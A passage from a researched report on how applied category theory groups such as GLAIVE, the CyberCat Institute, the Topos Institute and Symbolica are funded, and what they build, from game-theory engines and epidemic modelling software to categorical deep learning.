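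Safeguarded AI, the UK programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, paid for much of this new work. It funded GLAIVE's first project and Capucci's project comparing the logics that people use to state what a system should do. ARIA, which runs the programme, still lists Capucci's project as active. The programme also funds work at Strathclyde, where Bob Atkey, who remains in the MSP Group, leads a project with Ekaterina Komendantskaya on verifying machine-learning systems. The project uses a quantitative logic, in which a statement can hold to a degree instead of being simply true or false.

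### The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification

Jade Master did her doctorate with John Baez and then worked in the MSP Group on the mathematics of verification. After working as a software engineer in industry, she "started a research lab to study AI Safety using categorical programming". GLAIVE became a company in July 2024. It is limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders, and its members promise to pay a small sum if it fails. In February 2025, Baez described it as a non-profit and named six people there: Master, Mihejevs, Videla, Braithwaite, Ghani and Hedges. Master and Mihejevs led the team for the Safeguarded AI project, which also included Videla and Braithwaite.

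Their project was to develop a type theory for "categorical programming", in which programmers could use the concepts of category theory directly. The simplest of these is a functor, a map from one category to another that preserves composition and identity arrows. Backpropagation relies on a functor that turns each smooth function into a lens.

Haskell programmers use functors every day, but only in a restricted sense, and the language doesn't check that the functors obey the rules. For example, it will accept a supposed functor on lists that applies a function to every item and then reverses the list. Applying the identity function should leave [1, 2, 3] unchanged, but this turns it into [3, 2, 1]. Languages with stronger types, such as Idris and Agda, can require a proof that the rules hold. The programmer then has to write a proof for each new functor, and for large constructions the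 proofs can become longer than the program.

GLAIVE was also meant to support more ambitious concepts, including Kan extensions, which extend a functor to a new category in the best available way, and the Grothendieck construction, which combines a family of categories into one. A version of the Grothendieck construction produces the category of lenses, so a language with it built in could derive the composition rule for lenses from something more general. According to the project description, existing languages don't support these structures. That seems too strong if it means they can't be defined in those languages, because the mathematical library of Lean, a widely used proof language, already has both. GLAIVE makes more sense as an attempt to let people program with them conveniently.

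The team planned to use the finished language to prove theorems that Safeguarded AI needed. ARIA now marks the project as closed, and GLAIVE does not appear to have released the language. Some related work is public, but it does not amount to the type theory that the project promised. Master has been writing enriched category theory in Idris 2. In an enriched category, the arrows between two objects can be replaced by something else, such as the distance between them. With distances, composition becomes the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Hedges has published a series of posts for the CyberCat Institute on designing a language in which every program is an optic.

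GLAIVE has kept its ties with the university. In *Transactions in Category Theory (TACT 2025)*, Master (2025) announced a one-day workshop at Strathclyde for people who apply category theory in different fields. The company is still active and moved to a new office in Glasgow in January 2026. A summary of its filings, CorpSignals's *Glasgow Lab For Ai Verification Ltd*, shows three directors and records that Master stopped being one on 18 May 2026. Company Record has no accounts for GLAIVE, and ARIA's project list gives no sums, so it is hard to tell how much money the company has had or how long it can continue. Master and Ghani are not on the team for GLAIVE's later project on automated mathematics, which has different backing.

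## How does the CyberCat Institute pay for research by starting companies?

The founders of the CyberCat Institute want companies to sell the results of categorical cybernetics research and use some of the money to help fund more research. This has happened once, when the start-up 20squares provided the money to set up the institute. Universities and public funders paid for much of the underlying research, and there is little public evidence that any later company has funded further research.

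### The plan

The CyberCat Institute said in March 2025 that its network of researchers dates from 2022 and the non-profit from 2024. The members were already calling themselves an institute in May 2022, when Hedges wrote in a post for the institute that they wanted to make collaboration between fields easier than it is in a university.

The network turned its first piece of software, the Open Game Engine, into a company called 20squares in 2023. The founders describe the company as independent and profitable, and say its success convinced them to register the non-profit institute.

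The institute is now supposed to repeat the process. Its members do basic research together, and it can apply for grants or take on contracts that require a registered non-profit. It then incubates the most promising technologies until they can become separate companies. It plans to spin off at least one or two a year. In March 2025 it was incubating several kinds of machine learning and work on mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an auction or other institution so that self-interested people produce a good result. The founders also hope to run summer schools and publish periodicals, but spin-offs take precedence.

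The weak point in the plan is how the money gets back to research. 20squares gave the institute its seed funding, but the founders don't mention any shares, licence fees or promised donations from later companies. A spin-off could therefore succeed without funding any more research in category theory.

### How the Open Game Engine works

The Open Game Engine is open-source software for building and analysing games out of open games, the composable fragments that Hedges and his co-authors introduced. Users write their models in a small language inside Haskell. Take the two bakers again, where a newcomer decides whether to open a shop and the established baker then keeps prices or cuts them. The established baker's part would look roughly like this:

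```
inputs    : newcomerMove ;
feedback  : ;
operation : dependentDecision "baker" (const [Keep, Cut]) ;
outputs   : reply ;
returns   : bakerPayoff newcomerMove reply ;
```

The baker sees `newcomerMove` and chooses `Keep` or `Cut`. These options are the same whatever the newcomer did. The baker's choice is called `reply`, and the last line calculates the baker's payoff from both moves. The feedback line is empty because this block sends nothing back to an earlier one.

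A similar block for the newcomer would output `newcomerMove`, and the engine connects the two blocks through the shared name. The newcomer's payoff line can also refer to `reply`, although the established baker moves later. *Reinforcement Learning for Open Games* (Karachalias and van der Silk, 2022) presents the Prisoner's Dilemma this way, with one block for each suspect and both decisions in each payoff line. The user can then wrap the whole game in an outer block and use it as a single operation in a larger game.

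To test a set of strategies, the user also has to supply the game's context, meaning its starting situation and any payoffs from outside the model. The design document *Symbolic Open Games* describes how the engine tests one player's strategy at a time while holding the others fixed. The engine tries every move the player could make, runs the rest of the game after each one and compares the payoffs.

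In the published theory, the result is simply yes or no. The software returns a fuller record, according to the CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025), including each player's move, the best available move and what the player could and couldn't see. Suppose the newcomer stays away and the established baker plans to keep prices. The main part of the record would be:

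| Player | Move | Payoff | Best move | Payoff from best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Stays away | 0 | Opens | 2 |
| Established baker | Keeps prices | 5 | Either | 5 |

This pair fails the test, and the record shows how much the newcomer loses by staying away, which is more useful to a market designer than a simple "no". *Symbolic Open Games* discusses improving the check with SMT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

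### An example from Ethereum

The most detailed public example is the CyberCat Institute's *A Software Engine For Game Theoretic Modelling* (2022), which models a simplified version of Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that grows one block at a time. People who have put down a deposit, called a stake, propose new blocks and vote on them.

Each episode of the model has one proposer and two validators. The proposer adds a block to the chain or waits. Each validator then votes for the block they regard as the legitimate end of the chain. Players whose choices lie on the branch with the most votes receive their rewards in the next episode.

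Messages can arrive late, so a dishonest proposer can hold a block back until the next proposer has added theirs. The late block may then draw votes away from the honest one. Other researchers had already described such attacks on an earlier version of Ethereum's protocol.

The modellers began with small blocks that only calculate something, such as where the chain ends. They added blocks for the decisions and the payments, grouped the two validators into one larger block, and finally assembled a whole episode. If Ethereum changed how it pays a validator, they would need to edit only the payment block. Because the rewards arrive an episode later, they supplied the starting chain and the future payments as the context. They then ran three checks:

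- When everyone follows the protocol, nobody gains by doing something else.
- When a late block appears next to the honest one, it is an equilibrium for both validators to vote for the honest block. It is also an equilibrium for both to vote for the attacker's.
- When the validators choose between the two blocks at random, the result is not an equilibrium.

The second result is the important one because it means the rewards alone don't protect the honest block. The third is harder to interpret. The modellers explain that random votes may contradict each other, leaving the validators with nothing, but that can't be the whole reason. If both validators voted by tossing a fair coin and only matching votes paid, each would match the other half the time whichever block they picked, so neither would gain by settling on one. Something else in the model must make one vote more profitable, perhaps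 the way it breaks ties.

Players who choose when to act were hard to model in the engine, so the modellers left time out altogether and inserted the delayed block by hand instead of using the engine to discover the attack. Composition made this easy, because the attack model needs only one more input and one more block, which merges the two versions of the chain.

The CyberCat Institute's *Open Game Engine* lists a grant from the Ethereum Foundation for analysing the incentives in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), such as token auctions.

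### From checking strategies to setting prices

The engine can also help a program learn a strategy. Each game then returns a numerical payoff instead of a yes or no, and a separate optimiser adjusts the strategy to increase the payoff. Hedges tried this in 2019 on an environmental model, using an early version that he said "almost melted my CPU". Philipp Zahn and a colleague later built a more robust version with RLlib, a Python library for reinforcement learning.

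Karachalias and van der Silk, then at the software company Tweag, used the same library to train agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. An agent facing an opponent that always defected learned to defect too. Two learning agents also learned to defect when training episodes were short, but they learned to cooperate when each episode had 100 rounds. Games with several steps took more work, because the engineers had to split them into smaller games by hand.

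The institute applies this method commercially to airline pricing. The CyberCat Institute's *The Untapped Potential of Game Theory in Revenue Management* (2025) reports a completed six-month pilot with a "major airline". Most pricing systems forecast demand without modelling how competitors will respond. Airlines also suit a compositional model because each flight is a separate pricing problem, but connecting passengers and competitors on several routes link the flights.

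The researchers could fix one airline's pricing policy and learn the best response to it, which comes with strong guarantees that the learning will converge. They could also train both airlines' policies at once, which has few such guarantees, though Hedges reports that it usually works very well in practice.

The institute has not named the airline, and neither of its posts on the pilot reports whether revenue rose. In March 2025 the founders counted the pricing engine among the technologies "crossing into startup territory" and called the airline a client. The later posts describe only a research pilot and do not name a pricing company.

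Independent research on US airlines gives some reason for caution. The working paper *Dynamic Price Competition* used daily prices and bookings to compare full competitive pricing with simple rules based on those of a large airline, and found that the simple rules brought in 4–5% more revenue. One reason, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Flying into uncharted territory*, is that competing airlines can cut prices until they sell too many seats early, leaving few for the late customers who pay more. The institute says its approach could help companies avoid such downward spirals, and the study did not test the institute's software. But an airline that pays for better responses to its competitor may lose the advantage once the competitor buys the same thing.

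Passengers have different interests again, because cooperation, the good outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, can mean that two sellers both keep prices high. The institute has a separate project on whether pricing algorithms learn to collude. The same software could help a regulator detect collusion or a seller profit from it.

### The quantum venture

The institute also says that a company with a "novel approach to quantum cryptography" left its network in 2024 with "significant venture funding". It does not name the company, which is probably NeverLocal. In the official UK register, Companies House's *Company Overview for NEVERLOCAL LTD (15978286)* dates its incorporation to 25 September 2024. NeverLocal and the institute are connected through Fabrizio Genovese. In *Compositionality*, Genovese and Zahn (2022) taught Ethereum developers about open games, and Genovese's slides for the workshop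 listed 20squares as his affiliation.

Genovese now works at NeverLocal on cryptography that uses quantum states, which nobody can copy. Genovese and Stambler (2025), in *A Note on Publicly Verifiable Quantum Money with Low Quantum Computational Resources*, propose a digital banknote made from "one-time memories". Each memory holds two secrets and lets its owner read only one. Anyone who receives the note opens a few memories at random and checks the secrets against a list signed by the issuer. A note with 100 memories lasts for ten checks if each check uses ten. A forger who splits the memories equally between two notes has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting either one past a check of ten.

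The scheme needs secure chips and a way to store quantum states, but not a full quantum computer. The longest storage times, over ten hours, currently require extreme cold. The scheme uses no category theory. If NeverLocal is the unnamed venture, it shows that people in the network can start a technology company, but not that categorical cybernetics is commercially useful.

NeverLocal was still active in 2026. Companies House records a confirmation statement dated 31 January, and EthCC's *Fabrizio Romano Genovese* lists a conference talk for the company in April. Neither source shows how much money the company has raised.

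### What the companies have paid for

The institute met its target in 2024 if the pricing engine counts as a spin-off. It does not appear to have announced another by late 2026. In March 2025, the founders still described a full staff as something for "the near future". They gave no figures for 20squares' profits or its seed funding, and no public accounts appear to confirm either.

Doctoral grants and university posts at Strathclyde supported most of the theory, so 20squares seems to have paid more for an organisation around this research than for the research itself.

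The institute's public output is mostly a blog. Its *Categories* page listed 37 posts in December 2025, on subjects from supply chains to user interfaces. Ten were under economics and three under AI safety, including a proposal to study the risks of AI in markets. The posts also include Hedges's series on language design, so members can clearly still follow their curiosity. Work on game theory has depended more on the client. In July 2026 the institute's *Archive of category 'game theory'* had only two posts from 2025, both about airline pricing, and none since.

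Commercial clients give the researchers real problems and a reason to make their software fast. Hedges moved the optimiser outside the open-games code partly to make learning fast enough. But a client may want secrecy, and other researchers can't judge the airline model without its data or results. Problems that no company owns are harder to fund this way, and the founders originally wanted to apply cybernetics to politics and ecology as well as business.

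The institute's work on governance has relied on outside money. The International Centre for Mathematical Sciences paid for and hosted a workshop in Edinburgh that the institute helped to organise, for roughly equal numbers of social scientists and category theorists. Participants discussed how large groups govern themselves, and whether "institutional grammar", a standard way of breaking written rules into parts, could help to turn those rules into open games. Researchers currently have to build the game for each word by hand, which works only for tiny examples. A copy of the post about the workshop survives in bmorphism's *cybercatsup* archive on GitHub.

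## What does the Topos Institute do, and who pays for it?

The Topos Institute is a non-profit research organisation with offices in Berkeley, California, and Oxford. Its researchers develop mathematics for systems of interacting parts, and software that helps people build models of those systems. Grants and donations fund its work, whereas the CyberCat Institute hopes to get its money from companies. Topos spent about $2.5 million in the year to September 2025. Until 2024 nearly all of its government money came from the US Department of Defense. Most of the growth since then has come from Britain.

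### Two founders, two countries

Topos's founders, Brendan Fong and David Spivak, also wrote *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, an introduction to applied category theory. Fong had helped organise the 2018 meeting in Leiden, and Spivak had been a research scientist at MIT. They planned the institute for ten months and incorporated it in October 2019, according to the institute's *Spring 2021 Report* (2021), but its *The Journey So Far, and The Path Ahead* (2022) gives the month as November. The institute opened on 1 January 2021 with three people and had ten staff by September 2022.

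The first board members were Spivak, Ilyas Khan and Edward Kmett. Khan, the chair, had founded the quantum software company Cambridge Quantum Computing. Kmett, a leading Haskell programmer, was then working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The first researchers included Toby Smithe, who was working on the mathematics of perception and action, and Evan Patterson, who led development of the institute's modelling software.

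Fong and Spivak wanted the Topos Institute to do more than mathematical research. Topos Institute's *Work* describes it as an experiment in combining research, technology development and public service. The staff acknowledge that the public service, working with the people their technology is supposed to benefit, is still at an early stage.

The institute had a small Oxford office from the start, but the separate British organisation, Topos Research UK, was only incorporated on 8 July 2024, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for TOPOS RESEARCH UK (15823588)*. The relationship between the two bodies is a little unclear. Topos Institute's *Legal information* calls them "legally independent", but the auditors treat the British one as a wholly owned subsidiary and combine the two sets of accounts. Topos Research UK is limited by guarantee and has no shares, so "owned" presumably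 means that the American institute controls it in some other way.

### Polynomial functors

Spivak mainly studies polynomial functors, which he uses to describe how systems interact. This is the part of Topos's work closest to categorical cybernetics. He writes on his website that he is "completely enthralled" with polynomial functors, and the institute's tax return for 2024, *FY24 Form 990*, lists them among the year's research highlights.

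The idea starts with a system's interface, meaning what it can show to the outside world and what it can accept in return. Take a drinks machine with two displays. "Insert coin" accepts two inputs, a coin or nothing. "Choose a drink" accepts three: tea, coffee or a refund. The polynomial has one term for each display, with the number of inputs as the exponent:

y² + y³

The variable y stands for the set of states the machine could be in next. Suppose the machine has two internal states. In each state, it must show a display and have a next state for every input that display accepts. There are 2² = 4 ways to do this with the first display and 2³ = 8 with the second, so each state has 12 possible behaviours, and the two states together allow 12 × 12 = 144 possible machines with this interface. The polynomial is a functor because it turns any set of states into a set of behaviours, and any function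 between sets of states into a function between the corresponding sets of behaviours.

An arrow from one polynomial p to another polynomial q has two parts:

- a forward function φ, from the displays of p to the displays of q
- for each display i of p, a backward function from the inputs that q accepts at φ(i) to the inputs that p accepts at i

Polynomials are the containers that André Videla used at Strathclyde under another name, and these arrows are the same lenses between them.

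Arrows of this kind can also wire systems together. Imagine a room that shows its temperature and accepts "on" or "off", and a thermostat that shows "on" or "off" and accepts a temperature. The wiring sends each one's display to the other's input. At each step the room warms by two degrees if it receives "on" and cools by one if it receives "off". The thermostat switches to "on" if it receives a temperature below 20 and to "off" otherwise. Both update at the same moment, so each reacts to what the other showed a step earlier:

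| Step | Room | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | Off |
| 1 | 18 | On |
| 2 | 20 | On |
| 3 | 22 | Off |
| 4 | 21 | Off |
| 5 | 20 | Off |
| 6 | 19 | Off |

After six steps the system is back where it started, and it will keep swinging between 18 and 22 degrees. Neither part would oscillate alone, because with a constant input the room would get steadily hotter or colder and the thermostat would stay as it was. The oscillation comes from the wiring and the delay, and we can compute it mathematically from the two parts.

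The wiring can also change. Spivak and Brandon Shapiro, a colleague at Topos, developed a theory of systems that reorganise themselves in response to what passes through them, and applied it to deep learning and prediction markets. Suppose a group gives equal weight to two forecasters. One puts the chance of rain at 80% and the other at 40%, so the group's forecast is 60%. If it rains, the group can multiply each person's weight by their forecast and divide by the group's forecast. The weights become two thirds and one third. If both people make the same forecasts the next day, the group's forecast will be 67%. The weights of a neural network can similarly be seen as wiring that feedback adjusts during training.

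Modelling a system with polynomial functors requires already knowing its rules, such as how the room heats up in the thermostat example. A heating engineer could work out that example without any category theory, but the same rules for combining parts also apply to markets and neural networks, including systems whose available inputs change as they run. Spivak and Nelson Niu have written an open-access textbook on the theory, and Spivak presented it as a keynote at a 2022 conference on artificial general intelligence.

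His newer project is more speculative. In Topos Institute's *Postdoctoral Researcher [CA-2026-postdoc-01]* (2026), the institute advertised for someone to study how "working language" forms and improves. The term means symbols that guide physical activity, as DNA directs the making of proteins or a contract directs what people do. Applicants had to be comfortable with problems that "aren't yet fully formalized".

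### Modelling epidemics

Topos's applied work began with software for scientific models, which had an obvious use in the pandemic. Many epidemiologists draw stock and flow diagrams. A stock is a quantity, such as the number of people who could catch a disease, and a flow moves people from one stock to another. Each diagram represents a set of differential equations, which a computer can solve to predict how the stocks will change.

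Large diagrams are hard to build and check, as Nathaniel Osgood and Xiaoyan Li of the University of Saskatchewan knew from building a COVID-19 model that the Canadian government used. At the time, most people who worked with these diagrams used AnyLogic, a program that couldn't assemble a large model from smaller ones. In *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (2022), Baez, Li and colleagues, including Patterson and Sophie Libkind, worked out how to join diagrams at the stocks they share.

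For example, one team might model infection as a flow from susceptible to infected people, while another models vaccination as a flow from susceptible to vaccinated people. Suppose there are 900 susceptible people and 10 infected ones. The infection model gives 0.0005 × 900 × 10 = 4.5 new infections a day, and the health service vaccinates 1% of susceptible people a day, or 9. When the modeller joins the two diagrams at "susceptible", the software adds the flows, so the number of susceptible people falls by 13.5 a day. Each team can test its own model first, and neither has to rewrite the other's equations.

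Combining the models this way works only if they affect each other solely through the stocks they share. If the vaccine sometimes fails, the combined model also needs a flow from vaccinated to infected people. Neither team has drawn that flow, and the software can't detect that it's missing.

A different operation splits a model into groups. If a disease model has three stages and the modeller wants three age groups, the full model needs nine stocks and up to nine routes of infection, since people of each age can infect people of every age. The modeller can describe the stages once and the age groups once, and the software combines them. *Compositional System Dynamics* (Li, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) puts joining and splitting into one mathematical framework, which also covers simpler diagrams that show only what influences what.

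Topos and its collaborators turned this into programs, first as libraries for the programming language Julia and then as ModelCollab, which runs in a web browser. ModelCollab users could save small diagrams and reuse them in several larger models, as John Baez explained in Topos Institute's *Categories for Epidemiology* (2023). A summer school taught 20 epidemiologists to use the Julia libraries. By September 2022 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation was trying out a related method for malaria models, and researchers at California's public health department had expressed interest in modelling influenza and COVID-19 together. Neither the trial nor the expression of interest shows that a health agency came to rely on the software.

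### Building a model in CatColab

Topos's main software project is now CatColab, a website where people can build models together. Topos introduced it in October 2024 and wants anyone "from citizen to scientist" to be able to use it. A user first chooses a logic, which determines what kinds of things the model can contain. The model itself is a list of declarations in a notebook, with ordinary text between them. Analyses, such as a picture or a simulation, are separate from the model, so the same model can have several. Topos Institute's *CatColab* explains these terms and advertises paid consulting for people who want help.

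The Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) gives a short example. The user chooses the logic of causal loop diagrams, where an arrow with a plus sign means that more of one thing leads to more of another, and one with a minus sign means that it leads to less. The first model has two variables, `Prey` and `Predator`, and two arrows. The `feeds` arrow runs from prey to predator with a plus sign, because more prey means more food for predators. The `eats` arrow runs from predator to prey with a minus sign.

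The user then starts a second model with three variables, for foxes, rabbits and grass. Instead of drawing the arrows again, they add a cell called "Instantiate", choose the predator–prey model and specify that the grass is the prey and the rabbits are the predator. They do it a second time with the rabbits as the prey and the foxes as the predator. If they name the two copies Rabbit–Grass and Fox–Rabbit, the new model has these arrows:

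| From | To | Sign | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Rabbits | + | Rabbit–Grass.feeds |
| Rabbits | Grass | − | Rabbit–Grass.eats |
| Rabbits | Foxes | + | Fox–Rabbit.feeds |
| Foxes | Rabbits | − | Fox–Rabbit.eats |

The two copies have four variables between them, but the finished model has only three because the copies share the rabbit variable. This lets the user draw conclusions that neither copy contains. Foxes reduce the number of rabbits, and rabbits reduce the amount of grass. Multiplying the two minus signs gives a plus, so more foxes mean more grass.

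Signs don't show how large an effect is. If a disease kills half the foxes, the diagram suggests more rabbits and less grass, but the user can't predict whether the rabbits will then starve without numbers and a logic that can use them.

In version 0.4, released by January 2026, composition worked only for the simplest family of logics. Users could join two models of which species eat which, for example. They couldn't yet join Petri nets, which describe processes that use up some things and produce others, such as the reactions by which a bacterium breaks down glucose. They could simulate an individual Petri net in two ways and check whether it could reach a given state. Topos planned to extend composition to more logics, and it released two further versions by June.

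CatColab still seems to have few users outside Topos's circle. *ACT for Public Health* (Baez, June 2025) pointed other category theorists to a set of examples by students at a computational epidemiology laboratory. Osgood, who had announced the examples, had been working with Topos for years. In January 2026 the staff wrote that CatColab was far enough along for them to start serious conversations with experts in other fields about those experts' needs. The software also implements ideas from the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), which the forum text *ACT for modeling* describes as crucial to Topos Research UK's plans for Safeguarded AI.

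### Where the money comes from

Topos's income has risen about tenfold since its first financial year. ProPublica's *Topos Institute*, which collects the institute's tax returns, gives revenue of $256,371 for the year to September 2020 and $1,830,535 for the year to September 2024. The institute lost $70,984 in the 2024 financial year, its only loss in those five years. Topos Institute's *Consolidated Financial Statements* give revenue of $2,717,916 and a surplus of $261,743 for the year to 30 September 2025.

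Governments provided $1,765,342 of the 2025 total, and private donors and foundations provided $915,693. Income from US federal agencies fell by about 6%, from about $979,000 the year before to about $924,000. Its share of the total fell from 53% to 34%, mostly because the total grew.

| Source of income | Year to September 2024 | Year to September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | about $979,000 | about $924,000 | about −$55,000 |
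| Other governments | about $2,000 | about $841,000 | about +$839,000 |
| Private grants and donations | $795,474 | $915,693 | +$120,219 |
| Investments and other | $54,616 | $36,881 | −$17,735 |
| Total | $1,830,535 | $2,717,916 | +$887,381 |

The 2025 split between federal and other government money comes from a rounded percentage, so it could be off by about $14,000 in either direction. Even with that error, other governments account for almost all of the growth.

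Topos Research UK booked $582,279 of that government money. The other $259,000 or so went to the American institute, and at least some of it was probably British too. At the end of September 2025, UK government agencies owed the two bodies about $192,000. The British body was owed only $99,254 in total, from all sources, so the UK government must have owed the American institute at least $93,000. The auditors do not name the agencies, but ARIA, which runs Safeguarded AI, is very likely the main source, because it is the only British public body that Topos thanks on its *Team* page.

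The surplus includes $123,951 made by Topos Research UK and a $157,330 rise in money that donors have restricted to particular purposes. Without those two amounts, the American institute spent $19,538 more than it received.

Wages made up about 60% of the year's spending of $2,456,173. Management and general costs made up 35%, roughly the same as the year before. Legal costs rose from $18,739 to $81,546 in the first full year with an organisation in each country. According to the 2024 tax return, the senior researchers Fong, Spivak and Patterson each earned between $124,000 and $132,000 before benefits.

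### How long could Topos last?

On 30 September 2025, Topos had $1,394,722 in financial assets it could expect to use within a year. At the 2025 rate of spending, that would last just under seven months. The total includes $384,688 that funders still owed. The cash and certificates of deposit alone would last about five months.

Topos also had $2,364,354 in conditional grants that it had not yet counted as income, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Funders have promised this money over two years, but Topos has to meet their conditions first, which often means doing the research and then claiming back the cost. If the money arrives evenly, it will cover a little under half of each year's spending at the 2025 level. But Topos can't use these grants as savings, and a funder that pays late or withdraws could quickly cause trouble.

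### The Pentagon's part

Every dollar of federal money that Topos spent in the year to September 2024 came from the Department of Defense. The auditors list each award in Topos Institute's *FY24 Single Audit Reports*, and Topos Institute's *FY23 Single Audit Reports* covers the year before:

| Source | Award | Year to September 2023 | Year to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | FA9550-20-1-0348 | $296,508 | $99,829 |
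| Air Force | FA9550-23-1-0133 | $50,935 | $148,529 |
| Air Force | FA9550-23-1-0376 | $2,752 | $331,693 |
| Air Force | FA9550-24-1-0012 | – | $39,265 |
| Defense, through the University of Florida | SUB00003037 | $115,916 | $25,814 |
| Defense, through the University of Florida | SUB00003357 | $391,893 | $333,489 |
| National Science Foundation | 2216871 | $13,300 | – |
| Total | | $871,304 | $978,619 |

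The Air Force money comes from a programme for basic research. In 2021 Topos credited the Air Force Office of Scientific Research with supporting its work on "connected intelligence", including polynomial functors, so the military has partly funded the theory that Spivak applies to language and markets. The Florida money probably began with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), because Topos thanks DARPA as a funder and the programme number in the audit is one that DARPA uses. The money may have paid for modelling software, since Topos develops some of its Julia libraries with researchers at Florida. In a 2022 advertisement for a software engineer in Berkeley, Topos gave the source of the salary as ["Federal DOD"](Topos Institute).

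Military agencies have long paid for pure mathematics in the United States, and Topos publishes its research openly. But its stated mission is to shape technology for public benefit, and ethics was one of the four themes of its 2022 annual report. Fong and Alejandra Arciniegas had reviewed ways for research institutes to stay accountable to the public. In the annual report, Topos thanks the Air Force office and DARPA among its supporters but doesn't discuss what military funding means for its mission.

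The auditors found one weakness in how Topos handled federal money in 2024. It had charged a few costs wrongly, and the auditors questioned $3,494. They give 14 September 2026 as the end date for the awards on the 2024 list, so Topos has needed extensions or new awards to keep its federal income steady.

The private money is more varied, and has come from Khan's foundation, the quantum company Quantinuum, Mozilla, Chevron and donors interested in AI safety. In 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism paid for a Topos meeting on AI safety.

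### What changed in 2026

Topos Research UK became a registered charity on 26 January 2026, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance TOPOS RESEARCH UK*. The institute was hiring in the UK and the US that year. Topos Institute's *Postdoctoral Researcher [UK-2026-TTT]* (2026) is a January advertisement for a researcher in Oxford to apply type theory to modelling. Topos Institute's *Postdoctoral Researcher [CA-2026-postdoc-02]* (2026) is a March advertisement for a post in Berkeley on the mathematics of statistical models. The post runs until March 2027 unless Topos extends it. By 9 November the institute had also advertised for another postdoc and several software engineers in Oxford, and a type theorist in Berkeley.

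No headline on the institute's blog up to that date mentions a new leader or a major new funder. Spivak, who now works mostly from Texas, is "Senior Scientist and Institute Fellow", a title he already had in the 2023 tax return. Blake Borgeson, a biotechnology entrepreneur who also sits on MIRI's board, had joined the institute's board by the 2024 return.

Topos Institute's *Principal Research Engineer [UK-2026-PRE]* (2026) advertised the most ambitious of the new jobs. For £72,000 to £84,000 a year, the engineer would start an Oxford team that builds mathematical software for Topos's own projects and for outside clients in government and industry. They would begin with one or two engineers and a similar number of contractors, and would also apply for UK government grants. Selling this kind of work could make Topos less dependent on grants, but in the year to September 2024 the institute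 earned only $32,865 from services, less than 2% of its revenue.

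## What happened when venture capital backed category theorists at Symbolica?

Symbolica, a Californian start-up, raised about $33 million from venture capitalists and promised to use category theory to build a new kind of AI model. It hired several category theorists in 2024, but by February 2025 some of them had left after disagreements with the founder. As of 2026, it offers tools for running AI agents on other companies' models, and the tools don't appear to use category theory.

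### From Tesla to category theory

George Morgan worked on Tesla's self-driving software for four years and left in 2022. According to *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer* (Goldman, 2024), Morgan had argued with Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, who wanted bigger models trained on more data. Morgan thought a cleverer design might matter more than size. He wanted models that could work through a problem by rules instead of just predicting the next word.

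Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, gave Morgan $2 million to get started. Goldman reports that the money was to show that category theory could help AI to reason. But Bruno Gavranović and Paul Lessard, two of Symbolica's research leads, wrote in a comment on Baez's *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024) that Morgan originally planned to make learning more efficient by rewriting hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. That approach was "eventually shown unviable", and the company turned to category theory only in about November 2023, when Gavranović had just finished his thesis at Strathclyde. Gavranović and Lessard were in a better position to know than Goldman, though they were also defending the new direction against suspicions of hype.

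By their account, a research plan for "categorical deep learning" and a text model then won over the investors. The plan included a paper written with researchers at Google DeepMind. Symbolica's engineers were building the model separately, and unlike GPT-style models, it did not produce its output one piece at a time.

Symbolica announced the larger investment on 9 April 2024. Reuters reported a $31 million round led by Khosla Ventures (Tong, in *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI*). Goldman's figure of $33 million seems to include the seed money, since VentureBeat gives the same figure as the total for both rounds. The company had 16 people. Khosla admitted that he didn't understand the paper, but told Goldman that "when these really smart people gravitate to an idea, it's an important idea".

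Morgan promised "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer", the design behind most large language models. He said the new models would need less data and that people could understand how they made decisions. The first product was to be a coding assistant, according to Semafor's *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman's approach to AI* (2024).

### Symmetry as an algebra

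The theory behind these promises is in *Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024), from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Engineers can describe a neural network by the requirements it must meet or by the calculations it performs. Gavranović and his co-authors wanted a single mathematical language for both.

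They started from geometric deep learning, which derives networks from symmetries. Suppose a network marks where the cat is in a photo. If the cat moves two pixels to the left, the mark should too. A network with this property is called equivariant.

Gavranović and colleagues describe equivariance using monads. A monad M turns each set X into another set M(X), which we can think of here as a set of instructions about the elements of X. It also has two functions:

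- η : X → M(X), which turns an element into the instruction to leave it alone
- μ : M(M(X)) → M(X), which merges an instruction about an instruction into a single one

For symmetries, M(X) is G × X, where G is a group of reversible transformations. The pair (g, x) means "apply g to x". The function η sends x to (e, x), where e is the transformation that does nothing. The function μ sends (g, h, x) to (gh, x), where gh means "apply h, then g".

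An algebra of the monad is a way of carrying out the instructions. It consists of a set A and a function a : M(A) → A that obeys two rules. Carrying out η(x) must give back x, and merging two instructions before carrying them out must give the same answer as carrying them out one at a time. For symmetries, these are the usual rules for a group acting on data.

An arrow between two algebras is a function f that gives the same result whether we carry out an instruction g before or after applying f. If g·x is the result of applying g to x, this means f(g·x) = g·f(x), which is the definition of equivariance.

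The smallest example is a picture with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, whose only symmetry is swapping them. A linear layer with four weights outputs px₁ + qx₂ and rx₁ + sx₂. If swapping the inputs must swap the outputs, then px₂ + qx₁ must equal rx₁ + sx₂ for every picture. So p = s and q = r, and the layer has only two independent weights. With p = 3 and q = 1, it turns (5, 2) into (17, 11) and (2, 5) into (11, 17).

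Researchers already knew that the same requirement on larger pictures gives convolutional layers, a standard tool in image recognition. Gavranović and colleagues extended the description to networks that don't come from symmetries.

### From lists to recurrent networks

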